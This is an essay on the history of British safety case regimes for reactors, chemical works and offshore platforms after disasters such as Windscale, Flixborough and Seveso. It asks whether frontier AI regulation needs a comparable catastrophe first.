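# Disasters behind Britain's safety case regimes and the lack of any comparable AI catastrophe

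## What a safety case regime is, and the claim that it takes a disaster to get one

In a safety case, the operator of something dangerous sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular operation is safe enough in a stated setting. Since the 1960s, British law has come to require safety cases from the operators of nuclear reactors, large chemical works, offshore oil and gas platforms and railways. The body of law that requires them in each industry is called a safety case regime. Accounts of these regimes usually start with an accident. A chemical plant exploded at Flixborough in 1974, the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in 1988, and trains collided at Clapham later that year and at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. An official inquiry followed each accident and, according to the usual account, new law followed the inquiry.

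Many people conclude from this history that a country gets such a law only after a disaster. This matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers write safety cases, and by December 2026 there had been serious AI incidents but no catastrophe like Piper Alpha and no British law requiring a developer to get approval. Supporters of such a law have no reason to wait for a disaster unless the conclusion is right, in which case they can do little except draft the law in advance.

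### A claim, an argument and some evidence

The standard British definition of a safety case comes from a defence standard. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objective (what would count as safe enough), the argument, the evidence, and the scope within which the other three hold.

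In an invented example, a water company receives liquid chlorine by road tanker fifty times a year at a treatment works near a village. The company claims that unloading the chlorine exposes no villager to more than a one-in-a-million chance of death in any year. Its argument is that a serious leak happens only if the hose bursts and the automatic valve that should then close sticks. Hoses burst once in 1,000 deliveries and the valve sticks once in 200 attempts, so both happen together about once in 200,000 deliveries, or once in 4,000 years. The wind also has to carry the gas towards the village, and the company puts the chance that a leak kills any given villager at 1 in 500. Each villager's annual risk is therefore one in two million, half the limit. The evidence for these numbers is the burst records for that type of hose, the log of valve tests, the gas dispersion model and a check of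 that model.

A good inspector would question the multiplication's assumption that the hose and valve fail independently. If a hard frost can both split the hose and jam the valve, the valve protects nobody when that happens. In the worst case, where the valve sticks every time the hose bursts, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The argument also omits the risk of a lorry reversing into the pipework. Its scope is narrow too. At 200 deliveries a year, the same calculation gives a risk of 1 in 500,000, so the safety case would no longer cover a company that expanded its works to that level, even if every valve performed as promised.

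Real safety cases have the same weak points. Wilkinson (2002), then an offshore safety official in the Australian government, doubted in *Safety Cases* that failure data for ordinary valves held for the huge, individually made shutdown valves on platforms and at gas terminals. Wilkinson also described a gas platform whose main export pipeline ran beside the sleeping quarters. A risk calculation indicated that nothing needed changing, but good engineering practice suggested otherwise, and the platform ended up with stronger blast walls, braced pipeline supports and an automatic pressure-release system.

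Buhl and colleagues say a safety case differs from a file of test results in that it is an argument about an outcome. A company can show that its design meets a standard, or that it ran the best available tests, without showing that the system is safe. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument succeeds. Critics reply that a good case is so hard to write and review that the document gives false comfort. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do. Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit comes from writing the case. While preparing one for a platform from the 1970s, an operator discovered long runs of pressure relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this.

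### Goals, rules and "reasonably practicable"

Safety cases are a form of goal-setting regulation, in which the law sets the safety result and the operator chooses and justifies the means of achieving it. Prescriptive regulation specifies the means. Wilkinson illustrates the difference with factory machinery. The Power Press Regulations 1965 prohibited using a press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 required every dangerous part of a machine to be securely fenced, but left the factory to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

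Prescriptive rules let an inspector check compliance in minutes, and many people credited the press rules, together with active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents. But somebody in government first has to know what the rules should require, which is hard when the technology is new. An operator can also obey every rule without considering what else might go wrong. In the usual history, which Buhl and colleagues repeat, this criticism grew stronger after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s and led to safety cases.

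Goal-setting regulation came out of a planned review which, as Wilkinson points out, was not a response to any particular disaster. A committee under Lord Robens set out its principles for British workplaces in a 1972 report, and the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 followed, along with a new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In practice, goal-setting and prescriptive regulation mix. Once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator's own account of how it will run the plant becomes, in effect, a set of prescriptive rules, and breaking them is an offence.

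The British standard is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, explains that an operator must act to avert a risk unless it can show that the money, time and trouble of doing so would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

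This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would reject a new shutdown valve that costs £3 million and averts harm worth £2 million. ALARP may well require the valve, because the cost is perhaps not grossly more than the benefit. In symbols, the operator must adopt a measure unless *C* > *d* × *B*, where *C* is the cost, *B* the value of the harm averted and *d* a factor larger than one. The guide gives no value for *d*, but says the disproportion can be greater where the risk is larger to begin with. In HSE's own examples, which are extreme, spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

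In most cases nobody does the calculation. Inspectors compare what they find with recognised good practice and expect operators to match it. Formal calculation is used for high hazards and new technologies, where there may be no good practice to follow. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) acknowledges that ALARP does not mean zero risk, so a plant can meet the test and still have an accident. Chemical sites have a differently worded duty, to take "all measures necessary", but HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* treats the two as equivalent.

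### Four degrees of legal force

"Safety case law" covers rules of very unequal strength. The British examples fall into four degrees.

The first degree is notification. Under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, or COMAH, anyone planning a site that will hold more than a listed quantity of a dangerous substance must tell the regulator before building starts. The notification lists the operator's name, the person in charge, the substances and their amounts, the planned activity, and anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. It contains facts but no argument. The regulator learns where the hazards are, so inspectors can visit those sites.

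The second degree is the safety report. COMAH sets a second, higher threshold quantity for each substance, and sites above it must send in a report demonstrating that the operator has identified the possible major accidents and taken the measures needed to prevent them and limit their effects. This report is effectively a safety case. Under the regulations as ministers made them in 2015, the operator of a new site may not start construction, or later start operating, until it has received the regulator's conclusions on the report. This is weaker than requiring approval, because the regulations do not say that the conclusions have to be favourable. To keep the plant shut, the regulator has to serve a notice prohibiting operation, which it must do where the precautions are "seriously deficient". If an inspector finds a report weak but cannot show serious deficiency, the regulator can press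 for improvements while the plant runs.

Degree three is acceptance, a regulator's formal decision that a safety case meets the legal requirements. The operation may not run without it. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require acceptance for oil and gas platforms. The operator must write the case, send it to the regulator at least six months before production starts (the regulator can shorten this) and have it accepted. Doubt now counts against the operator, because the platform can't run while the regulator is undecided. The regulator can also order revisions later. If it rejects the revised material, it may suspend the whole case, and the platform must then stop. Even without such an order, the operator must review the case thoroughly at least every five years.

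Degree four is a licence that the regulator can withdraw. Section 1 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* makes it an offence to use a site for a reactor without a nuclear site licence in force, and other sections cover licence conditions and revocation. The regulator has broad discretion over whether to grant a licence and on what terms, according to *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, an analysis by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers; only a corporate body can hold a licence, and it cannot transfer it.

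A licence is separate from a safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains that the regulator can grant a licence well before building work starts, once it is satisfied with the organisation and the site. The safety report for construction can follow, but the operator needs it before doing any work that affects nuclear safety. The regulator therefore licenses a company on a particular site, accepts a document about a particular installation, and uses the licence conditions to control each successive stage.

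Acceptance and licensing are both approval regimes, laws under which an activity needs a regulator's prior consent, whatever the statute calls it. Notification and safety reports are not approval regimes, so an accident that led only to a duty to notify is poor evidence that accidents produce them. The scale measures legal force, not how closely regulators scrutinise operators. A well-staffed regulator reading safety reports may scrutinise operators more closely than a weak one issuing licences, and Wilkinson counts a competent, independent regulator among the features that all the British regimes need.

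### What a public inquiry can and cannot do

In the standard story, an accident leads to a statute through a public inquiry, an official investigation, often led by a judge, that takes evidence in public and recommends changes. A minister decides whether to hold one, appoints the chair and, after consulting the chair, sets the terms of reference, which fix what the inquiry may look into. 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries*, a barristers' introduction, notes that the minister may later amend those terms in the public interest. The Scottish Government's *Public inquiries* adds that the minister controls the start date and can restrict public access to hearings or evidence. Within those limits, the inquiry runs independently of government.

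An inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can make witnesses testify and organisations hand over documents, which is its great advantage over a journalist or a parliamentary committee. The House of Commons Library lists this power first among the differences between statutory and informal inquiries. An inquiry may even demand material that turns out to be irrelevant, according to 5 Essex Chambers, which cites a case between the Cabinet Office and an inquiry's chair. The inquiries into Flixborough, Piper Alpha, Clapham and Ladbroke Grove all came before the 2005 Act and were held under older powers.

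An inquiry finds facts and gives advice, but its recommendations do not bind the minister who receives them. Only Parliament, or ministers using powers that Parliament has given them, can make law, and they have to find the money and answer to voters for the result. A government may accept all, some or none of the recommendations, and even a promise to accept them all creates no legal duty by itself. When a safety case regime follows an inquiry's recommendation, the political decision to create it still needs to be explained.

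The choice to hold an inquiry is political too. *How government inquiries succeed* (2025), by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, found that ministers tend to promise more than an inquiry can deliver, and that low public trust makes statutory inquiries seem like the best kind. In December 2025 the UK government had 19 inquiries running, the Scottish government six and the Northern Ireland executive two. With so many under way, an inquiry alone is a weak sign that the law will change.

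### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have a vocabulary for the way shocks turn into law. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 and used it loosely, for a crisis, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland tightened it in 1997, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, set out Birkland's definition in full. It has five features:

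- The event is sudden. A death toll that creeps up over twenty years does not qualify.
- It is relatively rare.
- People can reasonably call it harmful, or see in it the possibility of future harm. The second half lets in a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.
- The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a definable place or community of interest, such as one town or one workforce.
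- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, so that officials get no head start in deciding what it means.

COVID-19 killed millions and dominated politics, but DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it does not meet the classic definition because it was not sudden, experts had expected something like it, and it had no geographical bounds.

Birkland calls such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell how much attention an event will draw until its effects show (Birkland 2019, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*). Calling them potential also helps avoid a circular argument. If only the accidents that changed the law counted as focusing events, then focusing events would change the law by definition, and the theory would explain nothing.

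In Kingdon's larger theory, three things develop more or less separately: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists have prepared, and politics, meaning who governs, what interest groups want and how ministers read the public mood. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that law can change. A disaster can open a window, as can a worsening statistic such as a crime rate, but the disaster supplies only the problem. If nobody has a workable proposal ready, or the government dislikes regulation, the window can close with nothing done. Birkland notes that supporters of change hurry to attach their favoured solution to the event, while opponents try to delay action until alarm fades and people start to consider the costs.

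A public inquiry doesn't fit this account neatly. It can take years, which should help people who want to delay, but it may also produce the missing proposal, and its report puts the disaster back on the front pages the day it comes out.

### Necessary, sufficient, or only faster

The saying that it takes a disaster to get a safety case regime conflates three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

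One claim is that governments never adopt an approval regime without a disaster first. A single regime adopted without one would refute this. But almost every industry has had a fatal accident, and a defender of the claim who may reach back forty years or look overseas can almost always find one. A fair test therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for which events count. A reasonable rule would count only events that had Birkland's features, happened in the same industry, and were recent enough that lawmakers were plainly responding to them. Disasters abroad need separate treatment, because a country that legislates after another country's accident has shown that it need not wait for its own. It is also unclear how to count extensions of an existing regime to new activities. The 2015 offshore regulations, as since amended, apply the acceptance rule to carbon dioxide storage and hydrogen production,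 and an old oil platform disaster may still be the reason.

Another claim is that a disaster is sufficient, so an approval regime follows once enough people die. A disaster with all of Birkland's features would refute this if it was followed by no approval regime, or only by a weaker duty such as notification. The test needs a time limit, or a defender can always say that the law is still coming. Birkland has looked for an event's effects over the following two years, a period better suited to measuring changes in attention than in statutes. DeLeo and colleagues note that policy change often takes a decade or more to appear, so ten years seems a fairer limit for a new regime.

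The most modest claim is that a disaster only speeds up a law that was coming anyway. It is also the hardest to test, because it concerns what would have happened without the disaster. The evidence for it is mostly committee reports, draft regulations and consultations that predate the accident. Two findings would count against it. If the archives contain no proposal from before the disaster, the disaster did more than speed up the law. If a proposal was already under way and became law no sooner than originally scheduled, the disaster did not speed it up. It also helps to compare a similar industry or a neighbouring country that had the same proposal but no accident.

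Birkland credits focusing events with helping to break deadlocks as well as with accelerating trends, and people often confuse the two. A proposal that officials are steadily drafting will probably become law in time. A proposal that an industry or a ministry has blocked for ten years may never become law, so an accident that unblocks it is close to necessary for that law. A draft written before the accident could fit either case, so somebody has to find out whether anyone was about to act on it.

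Flixborough, Piper Alpha, Clapham and Ladbroke Grove cannot by themselves show whether a disaster is necessary or sufficient for a safety case regime. They are famous because in each case a disaster and a change in the law came close together. We would also need to look at regimes introduced without a disaster, to test whether one is necessary, and at disasters that left the law largely unchanged, to test whether one is sufficient. The four cases can help test the claim about speed if the papers from before each accident survive.

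## Nuclear plants and chemical works, 1957 to 1984: Windscale, Flixborough and Seveso

Nuclear power was the first of these industries to get an approval regime, shortly after a serious accident. In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, a state body, used the reactor and its twin next door to make plutonium, and shut both down permanently after the fire. Nobody died in the fire itself, but instruments as far away as London detected a rise in radioactivity. Parliament then passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959, which required a company or electricity board to have a licence to build or run a reactor.

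Histories of the industry usually link the fire to the new regulation. NDA Archives' *1960s*, an official account, and Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a trade magazine report on a 1999 anniversary conference, both give the fire as the cause. But Laurence Williams, the chief nuclear inspector, told that conference that the Act had not covered Windscale.

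### The fire and the 1959 Act

Ministers handled the fire and the licensing law separately. After the fire, Sir Alexander Fleck led the committees that examined the Authority's organisation and safety arrangements. In January 1958 the MP Arthur Palmer asked whether the government was considering an independent inspectorate for all nuclear establishments. Reginald Maudling, replying for the Prime Minister, said only that the Authority ought to study Fleck's report first, according to Hansard (1958), the official record of Parliament.

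Two weeks later, four months after the fire, the government announced that it would license reactors. The announcement, recorded in Hansard, answered a question about reactors run by "bodies other than the Atomic Energy Authority". In a July reply, also in Hansard, a minister said that the Authority was strengthening its own safety branch, as Fleck had advised, and that the government was drafting a licensing law for everybody else.

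Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, explained why the law was needed when he brought the Bill to the House of Lords that November. According to Hansard, he said that several nuclear power stations were under construction for the electricity boards, more were planned, and a private company had just started a research reactor at Aldermaston. The owners needed to know their obligations without delay. Mills mentioned the Windscale fire only to defend two limits in the Bill. Claims from the fire had come to less than £100,000, which suggested that a £5 million limit on an owner's liability was ample. He also saw no need to license the Authority, which ran Windscale, because it was already carrying out Fleck's recommendations.

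There was also a practical argument for the exemption. The Authority's reactors were experimental, and its staff knew more about them than anyone else in the country. Inspectors without the same expertise and near-daily contact with the work would have delayed it. Instead, the Prime Minister was to direct the Authority to follow the licensing department's codes of practice "so far as practicable". Fuel processing came under the Act around 1970. The Authority lost its exemption only in the 1990s, and the atomic weapons plants at Aldermaston and Burghfield lost theirs in 1997.

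The Act's other purpose, reflected in the word "Insurance" in its title, was to set rules for compensation. Under ordinary law, a neighbour who fell ill might have had to prove that the reactor's owner was negligent, and had three years to claim. The Act made the owner liable without proof of negligence, up to the £5 million limit, and required it to hold insurance or other cover for that sum. The Bill originally gave claimants ten years. Lord Wilmot objected that radiation damage could take twenty years to appear, and by the time the Commons debated the Bill in February 1959, the period was thirty years. Electricity boards and private firms would have needed these rules to run reactors sensibly even if there had been no fire at Windscale.

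Opening the Commons debate in Hansard (1959), Maudling said the government's existing control over reactor owners was theoretical and could not give regular assurance that they were building and running reactors to the highest standards. Sir Frank Soskice, for the opposition, doubted that a new licence was needed. He pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act 1946 already let a minister forbid the production of atomic energy except under licence, and said the House ought to hear what was wrong with that power. The government had therefore held a power of approval for eleven years before the Windscale fire, though it was not designed for safety.

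The fire probably sped up the legislation. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years*, an independent inspectorate "had already been proposed" and the fire hastened it. That account was written decades later and is weaker evidence than a dated proposal from before October 1957 would be. Ministers' silence about the fire as a motive also proves little, because they were launching a nuclear programme and had good reason not to present their Bill as a response to an accident. The exemption is stronger evidence that the fire was not the main motive, since a government legislating mainly because of Windscale would probably not have exempted the site.

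The Act came into force in April 1960, and Bradwell, one of the first stations it covered, opened in 1962. If ministers would have wanted licensing in place by then even without the fire, it brought the law forward by about two years at most.

Early licences also did not require the safety report that an operator must now write before construction. Wilkinson notes that a standard licence condition now requires an adequate safety case, but the pre-construction report grew out of a dispute at Hartlepool. In the early 1970s the inspectorate stopped work on reactors there because one inspector was unhappy with the design of the boilers. The redesign took nearly eighteen months and cost the Central Electricity Generating Board a great deal of money. The Board did not want inspectors to demand changes to half-built reactors again, so the pressure for a pre-construction report came partly from the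 Board itself, which would have to write it.

### The Robens report and the 1974 Act

Chemical works had no such regime. They came under general factory law, which was in a poor state by 1970. In May of that year Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, set up a committee under Lord Robens to review all of it, and the committee reported in June 1972.

The Robens committee found 30 Acts and 500 sets of regulations on workplace safety, according to Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, a lecture by the Scottish judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry. Each new law had dealt with one known danger, such as an unguarded machine, and most of them concerned physical conditions rather than how people organised the work. Esbester notes that these laws still left about five million workers unprotected. Robens gave the example of 270 accidents on 140 building sites in 1966, according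 to Allison (1995), in *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation*, a speech by a senior HSE official. Only 19% of the accidents could be put down to a breach of the law, so full compliance would not have prevented most of them.

Robens wanted one Act stating the basic duties, supported by regulations that set objectives and by codes of practice that filled in the detail. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 largely followed this plan. Section 2 requires employers to protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable, and section 3 extends a similar duty to anyone else the business may endanger, including people living nearby. Section 15 lets ministers make further safety regulations, so a new regime for chemical plants would no longer need its own Act of Parliament.

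This Act completed a reform that had begun four years earlier, and the Flixborough explosion at most eased its last few weeks. The Bill had its second reading in the Commons on 3 April 1974, the plant exploded on 1 June, and the Bill became law on 31 July. People often connect the Act with the disaster, and IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists it among the laws that followed the explosion in its *Flixborough incident summary*.

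Allison and Wilkinson make the opposite mistake and put the explosion shortly after the new regulators were set up. The Health and Safety Commission, which set policy, started work four months after the explosion, and HSE, which enforced the law, followed in 1975. The order matters because the government had no specialist body for major chemical hazards when the explosion happened, but was about to have a new regulator that could take the subject on.

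### Flixborough, 1 June 1974

The works at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, belonged to Nypro, which was owned jointly by the National Coal Board and Dutch State Mines. The plant made caprolactam, an ingredient of nylon, from cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol. The cyclohexane flowed through six large reactors in a row, hot and under pressure. If liquid in that state escapes, the pressure drops, much of it flashes into vapour at once, and the vapour spreads as a flammable cloud.

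In March 1974 staff found a crack in the fifth reactor, according to The Process Safety Report. They removed the reactor and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe, 20 inches across, so that production could continue. The pipe had a dog-leg bend because the two openings were at different heights. It had a flexible bellows at each end and rested on scaffolding.

The bend was the problem because it put the ends of the pipe out of line. Pressure inside a straight pipe pushes the two ends apart along a single line, but in a dog-leg it also exerts a turning force, and bellows resist sideways forces poorly. Nobody pressure-tested the finished pipework, according to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*.

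The bypass held for about two months. On Saturday 1 June the operators were starting the plant up again. HSE notes that they were short of nitrogen, which they used to keep air out of the equipment, and that this would have discouraged them from venting gas to reduce the pressure. Late that afternoon the pipe ruptured. A cloud of cyclohexane vapour drifted across the works, reached a fired heater and exploded at about 4.53 p.m. *Flixborough 50 Years On*, published in The Chemical Engineer, gives an estimate of the force as equivalent to 15 to 45 tonnes of TNT.

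All 18 people in the control room died, along with ten others on the site. Nobody outside the site died, but the police recorded 53 casualties there, and the blast damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories, according to *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard reference work. More than 3,000 villagers had to leave their homes for a time. On a normal working day, many more people would have been at the plant.

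Michael Foot, the employment secretary, appointed a Court of Inquiry on 27 June under the Factories Act 1961, chaired by the barrister Roger Parker. Its investigators held 173 interviews and commissioned research on the bellows. Calculations showed that the bypass could withstand normal running, but that the bellows would very probably "squirm", or buckle sideways, at about 10.3 bar. Parker's report reached the minister in April 1975. It concluded that an inadequately supported pipe had ruptured and released the cloud (Hansard, 1975). It also found that nobody at Nypro had realised that bridging the gap raised any design problem (The Press, *U.K. Inquiry Finding*, 1975).

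Some people have since argued that a fire at a nearby 8-inch pipe caused the bypass to fail, and The National Archives' catalogue still mentions the possibility. This makes little difference to the law, because on either account the company had altered a plant full of explosive liquid without anyone qualified asking what the alteration would do, and the control room stood where an explosion could kill everyone in it.

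A safety case might not have saved them. One written in 1973 would have described six reactors and the permanent pipework between them, but would not have covered the bypass. It could have helped there only if it had also committed Nypro to a proper engineering check of every modification, and Nypro had kept to it. But a competent reader of such a document would have questioned the control room's position.

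### The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards

After some disasters, it is clear what law is needed. Cullen gives the example of Hartley Colliery in Northumberland, where in 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later the law required every seam to have at least two ways out. A comparable rule after Flixborough would have covered temporary pipes, but it would not have stopped the next plant from failing in some other way.

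Parker's court investigated what had happened. Foot gave the wider question to a separate expert body, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, whose members took office in October 1974. Bryan Harvey, a former Chief Inspector of Factories, chaired it. In *Health and Safety in the British Regulatory State, 1961–2001*, the historian Sirrs (2016) uses archival records to show that Harvey had warned repeatedly about large chemical plants in the late 1960s. The danger was therefore known before 1974, but no government had been willing to act on it.

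The committee soon found that officials had no list of the dangerous sites. No law required companies to tell the regulator that they were running large chemical plants. Jim McQuaid, formerly HSE's chief scientist, told Sirrs that inspectors "didn't really know what was going on behind the factory fence".

The committee's first report, in May 1976, therefore began with a way to identify hazardous sites. Operators would notify the regulator of any site holding more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance. Each would then carry out a "hazard survey", setting out what could go wrong and what it had done about it. HSE's experts would read the survey and could demand a fuller "hazard assessment" if they were worried. To limit the harm from accidents that still happened, the committee wanted emergency plans, warnings to neighbours, and planning controls to keep houses away from plants. These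 proposals contained most of what later became the safety report.

The second report, in 1979, considered whether to go further and license chemical plants, as Parliament had licensed reactors. The committee decided against it because it thought licensing tended to shift responsibility from the operator to the official who signed the licence, and to discourage new designs. It preferred what it called "supervised self-regulation", in which the company makes the case for its own plant and the regulator challenges it. The third and last report came out in 1984.

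The argument about responsibility is serious, but it also applies to reactors, which nobody proposed to stop licensing. Licensing also needs a lot of expert staff, as Cullen points out, and HSE was short of them. MPs heard in 1982 that it needed 400 more inspectors to meet its legal duties. Its total staff fell by 3% in 1982/83, though the numbers working on nuclear and other hazardous installations rose. The government of the early 1980s would have struggled to run a licensing scheme for the chemical industry, whatever the committee had recommended.

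Meanwhile, residents of Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, were pressing for action to prevent an accident. Oil, gas and chemical works stood close to their homes, and since 1970 they had feared plans for another refinery. Their MP, Sir Bernard Braine, kept asking questions in the Commons. From March 1976 HSE helped to assess the island's risks, and its staff estimated how often a storage tank would fail. McQuaid thought this was the first attempt to estimate the probability of such an accident outside the nuclear industry and the space programme. Sirrs writes that regulators had previously assumed that a well-designed and well-run plant could not fail. Flixborough had already made that hard to believe, and the dispute over Canvey forced HSE to explain its calculations in public.

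The committee's simplest proposal was the first to become law, after six years. The Notification of Installations Handling Hazardous Substances Regulations 1982 required operators to give HSE basic information about sites that held more than the listed quantities of hazardous substances. This duty to notify is the weakest of the four degrees of legal force.

### Seveso and the 1984 regulations

HSE had meant to follow the notification rules with British regulations on hazard surveys, but an accident in Italy changed that plan. On 10 July 1976, two months after the committee's first report, a safety disc burst on a reactor at Icmesa's chemical works, 13 miles north of Milan. A cloud containing a highly toxic dioxin drifted over the town of Seveso. Nobody is known to have died in the release, but many people fell ill, and several pregnant women had abortions.

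The European Community responded by adopting the "Seveso Directive" in June 1982. A directive is a law that obliges each member state to pass rules achieving a stated result. This one required manufacturers to run their plants safely and, if they held more than a set amount of a listed substance, to send details of the substance and their precautions to a national authority, which in Britain was HSE. They also had to help local authorities to plan for an emergency and to tell the people nearby what might happen.

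Much of this was familiar to British officials. Allison says that emerging British ideas strongly influenced the directive, and Wilkinson and Sirrs agree. Allison and Wilkinson both worked in safety regulation and may have been inclined to exaggerate British influence, but the committee had published its scheme before the disc at Seveso burst, which supports their claim.

Britain implemented the directive through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations, which ministers made in December 1984. The regulations required a manufacturer with enough of a dangerous substance to write a safety report describing the substances, the installation, the management system, possible major accidents, and the measures to prevent them or limit their effects. Because some risk would remain however careful the company was, the regulations also required emergency plans for on and off the site.

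According to Allison and Cullen, HSE did not have to approve the report before the plant could run. Allison says companies had to submit their reports, but the regulations did not require HSE to accept them. Cullen adds that HSE could keep demanding improvements until it was satisfied with the information it had. Sirrs implies that approval was required, describing a "permissioning regime" in which the regulator assessed and approved safety cases. Allison and Cullen's account is better because Allison was describing the rules that HSE was then enforcing, and Cullen had compared them closely with the offshore regime. Sirrs may be applying to 1984 a label that fits later regimes.

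The 1984 regulations therefore belong in the second degree of legal force, because operators had to submit a safety report but did not need HSE to accept it before running the plant. If HSE thought a report was poor, the plant could keep running while HSE and the operator corresponded about it. To stop the plant, an inspector had to use the general power in the 1974 Act to prohibit work that carried a risk of serious injury. The inspector therefore had to judge that the plant was dangerous, whereas under an approval regime the operator would have had to show that it was safe.

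After later disasters, ministers widened the regulations without changing this. They amended them in 1987, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and again in 1988, after a warehouse fire at Sandoz in Switzerland. The 1988 amendment covered more storage sites. A second European directive led to the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999, the first version of COMAH. Operators now had to have a written policy for preventing major accidents and be able to prove to HSE at any time that they had taken all necessary measures. Allison, previewing these changes, thought they would narrow the gap with offshore platforms, whose safety cases needed acceptance. Some of the gap remained, since even the 2015 version of COMAH does not require acceptance.

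### What each accident contributed

Flixborough's main effect was to start work on rules for major chemical hazards. Harvey's warnings in the 1960s had not led to a law or even a list of sites, but within four weeks of the explosion the government had promised an expert committee. Sirrs concludes that concerted political action came only because of the disaster. Some of this might have happened anyway, because Robens had already called for regulators to look ahead at the risks of new technology, and the 1974 Act was about to create a body that could do so. But nothing suggests that anyone in government was drafting rules for major chemical hazards in May 1974, so the explosion seems to have done more than speed up a law already on its way.

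Seveso added few ideas to the British scheme, but it influenced when the law arrived and in what form, because it led to a European directive that required Britain to legislate. That requirement came while the government was cutting HSE's staff, when a purely British proposal might easily have stalled.

Europe may also have slowed Britain down, because officials who knew that a directive was coming had good reason to put their own hazard survey rules aside until they saw it. Probably both things happened. But waiting for Brussels does not seem to be the whole explanation for the delay, because the notification rules, which were much simpler and came from the committee's own proposals, still took from 1976 to 1982.

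Flixborough is also evidence against the claim that a disaster is sufficient to produce an approval regime. The explosion killed 28 people and meets every part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Ten years later, on 1 June 1984, the notification rules were the only part of the committee's scheme for operators that had become law. The safety report requirement followed six months later, but nobody had to accept the report. A public inquiry and a decade of expert work had not produced an approval regime, and the experts had advised against the strictest kind.

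Reactors had been put under licensing, the strictest kind of control, after the Windscale fire, which killed nobody at the time. The laws may differ because of when each was passed. In 1959 the electricity boards had six nuclear stations planned or under construction, and none was yet running. The boards were public bodies, and the government had exempted the one large operator that was already running reactors. One MP, David Price, compared the Bill to Parliament's decision to license drivers when the motor car arrived. By 1974 private companies had been running big chemical plants for years, and a licensing law would have made each of them ask permission to continue.

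## The North Sea, 1965 to 1995: Piper Alpha and Lord Cullen's inquiry

The 1984 regulations applied only on land. Oil and gas platforms in the North Sea had their own safety law, which also followed an accident.

### The Sea Gem and the Act of 1971

On 27 December 1965 the Sea Gem, a BP drilling rig, collapsed and sank, killing 13 men. Parliament had extended oil and gas licensing to the seabed only the year before. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) describes how the government, eager for the economic benefit, applied the 1930s licensing rules for wells on land to wells at sea almost word for word. Licensed companies had to obey the minister's safety instructions, and the minister told them to follow the petroleum industry's own code of practice.

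The government's power over licence holders was strong in theory but hard to use. The minister could revoke a licence, but there was no milder penalty, and the government could hardly take away an oilfield because somebody had skipped a step in a code. Subcontractors, who did much of the work, held no licences, so the threat of revocation did not apply to them.

The inquiry into the Sea Gem accident had no formal powers because no statute covered rigs. It recommended a statutory safety code with real penalties. A Labour government prepared the Bill, and its Conservative successor took it through Parliament. When Earl Ferrers introduced it in the Lords, he traced it directly to the Sea Gem (Hansard, 1971). By then, nearly 20 fixed platforms were producing gas in British waters, according to Hansard's *Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations)*.

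The Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971 was prescriptive. It left the detail to regulations, which ministers could change more quickly than an Act as the technology developed, but writing them proved slow. Paterson counts eleven sets between 1972 and 1980. The first to deal with the substance of health and safety appeared in 1976, more than ten years after the Sea Gem sank. The rules on controlling wells came last, when several of the largest fields had been producing for years.

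This scheme did not require a company to show that it could run a platform safely. Bodies such as Lloyd's Register surveyed and certified installations on the government's behalf, but they assessed only the structure and equipment and left the management of the work to the company.

### The Burgoyne committee

On land, the Health and Safety at Work Act had meanwhile replaced many detailed rules with general goals. In 1977 ministers extended its general duties offshore, but they kept the 1971 Act and went on writing regulations under it. Operators now had to follow two laws based on opposite ideas. The same inspectors enforced both laws. They worked for the Department of Energy's Petroleum Engineering Division, which also handled exploration and production licences.

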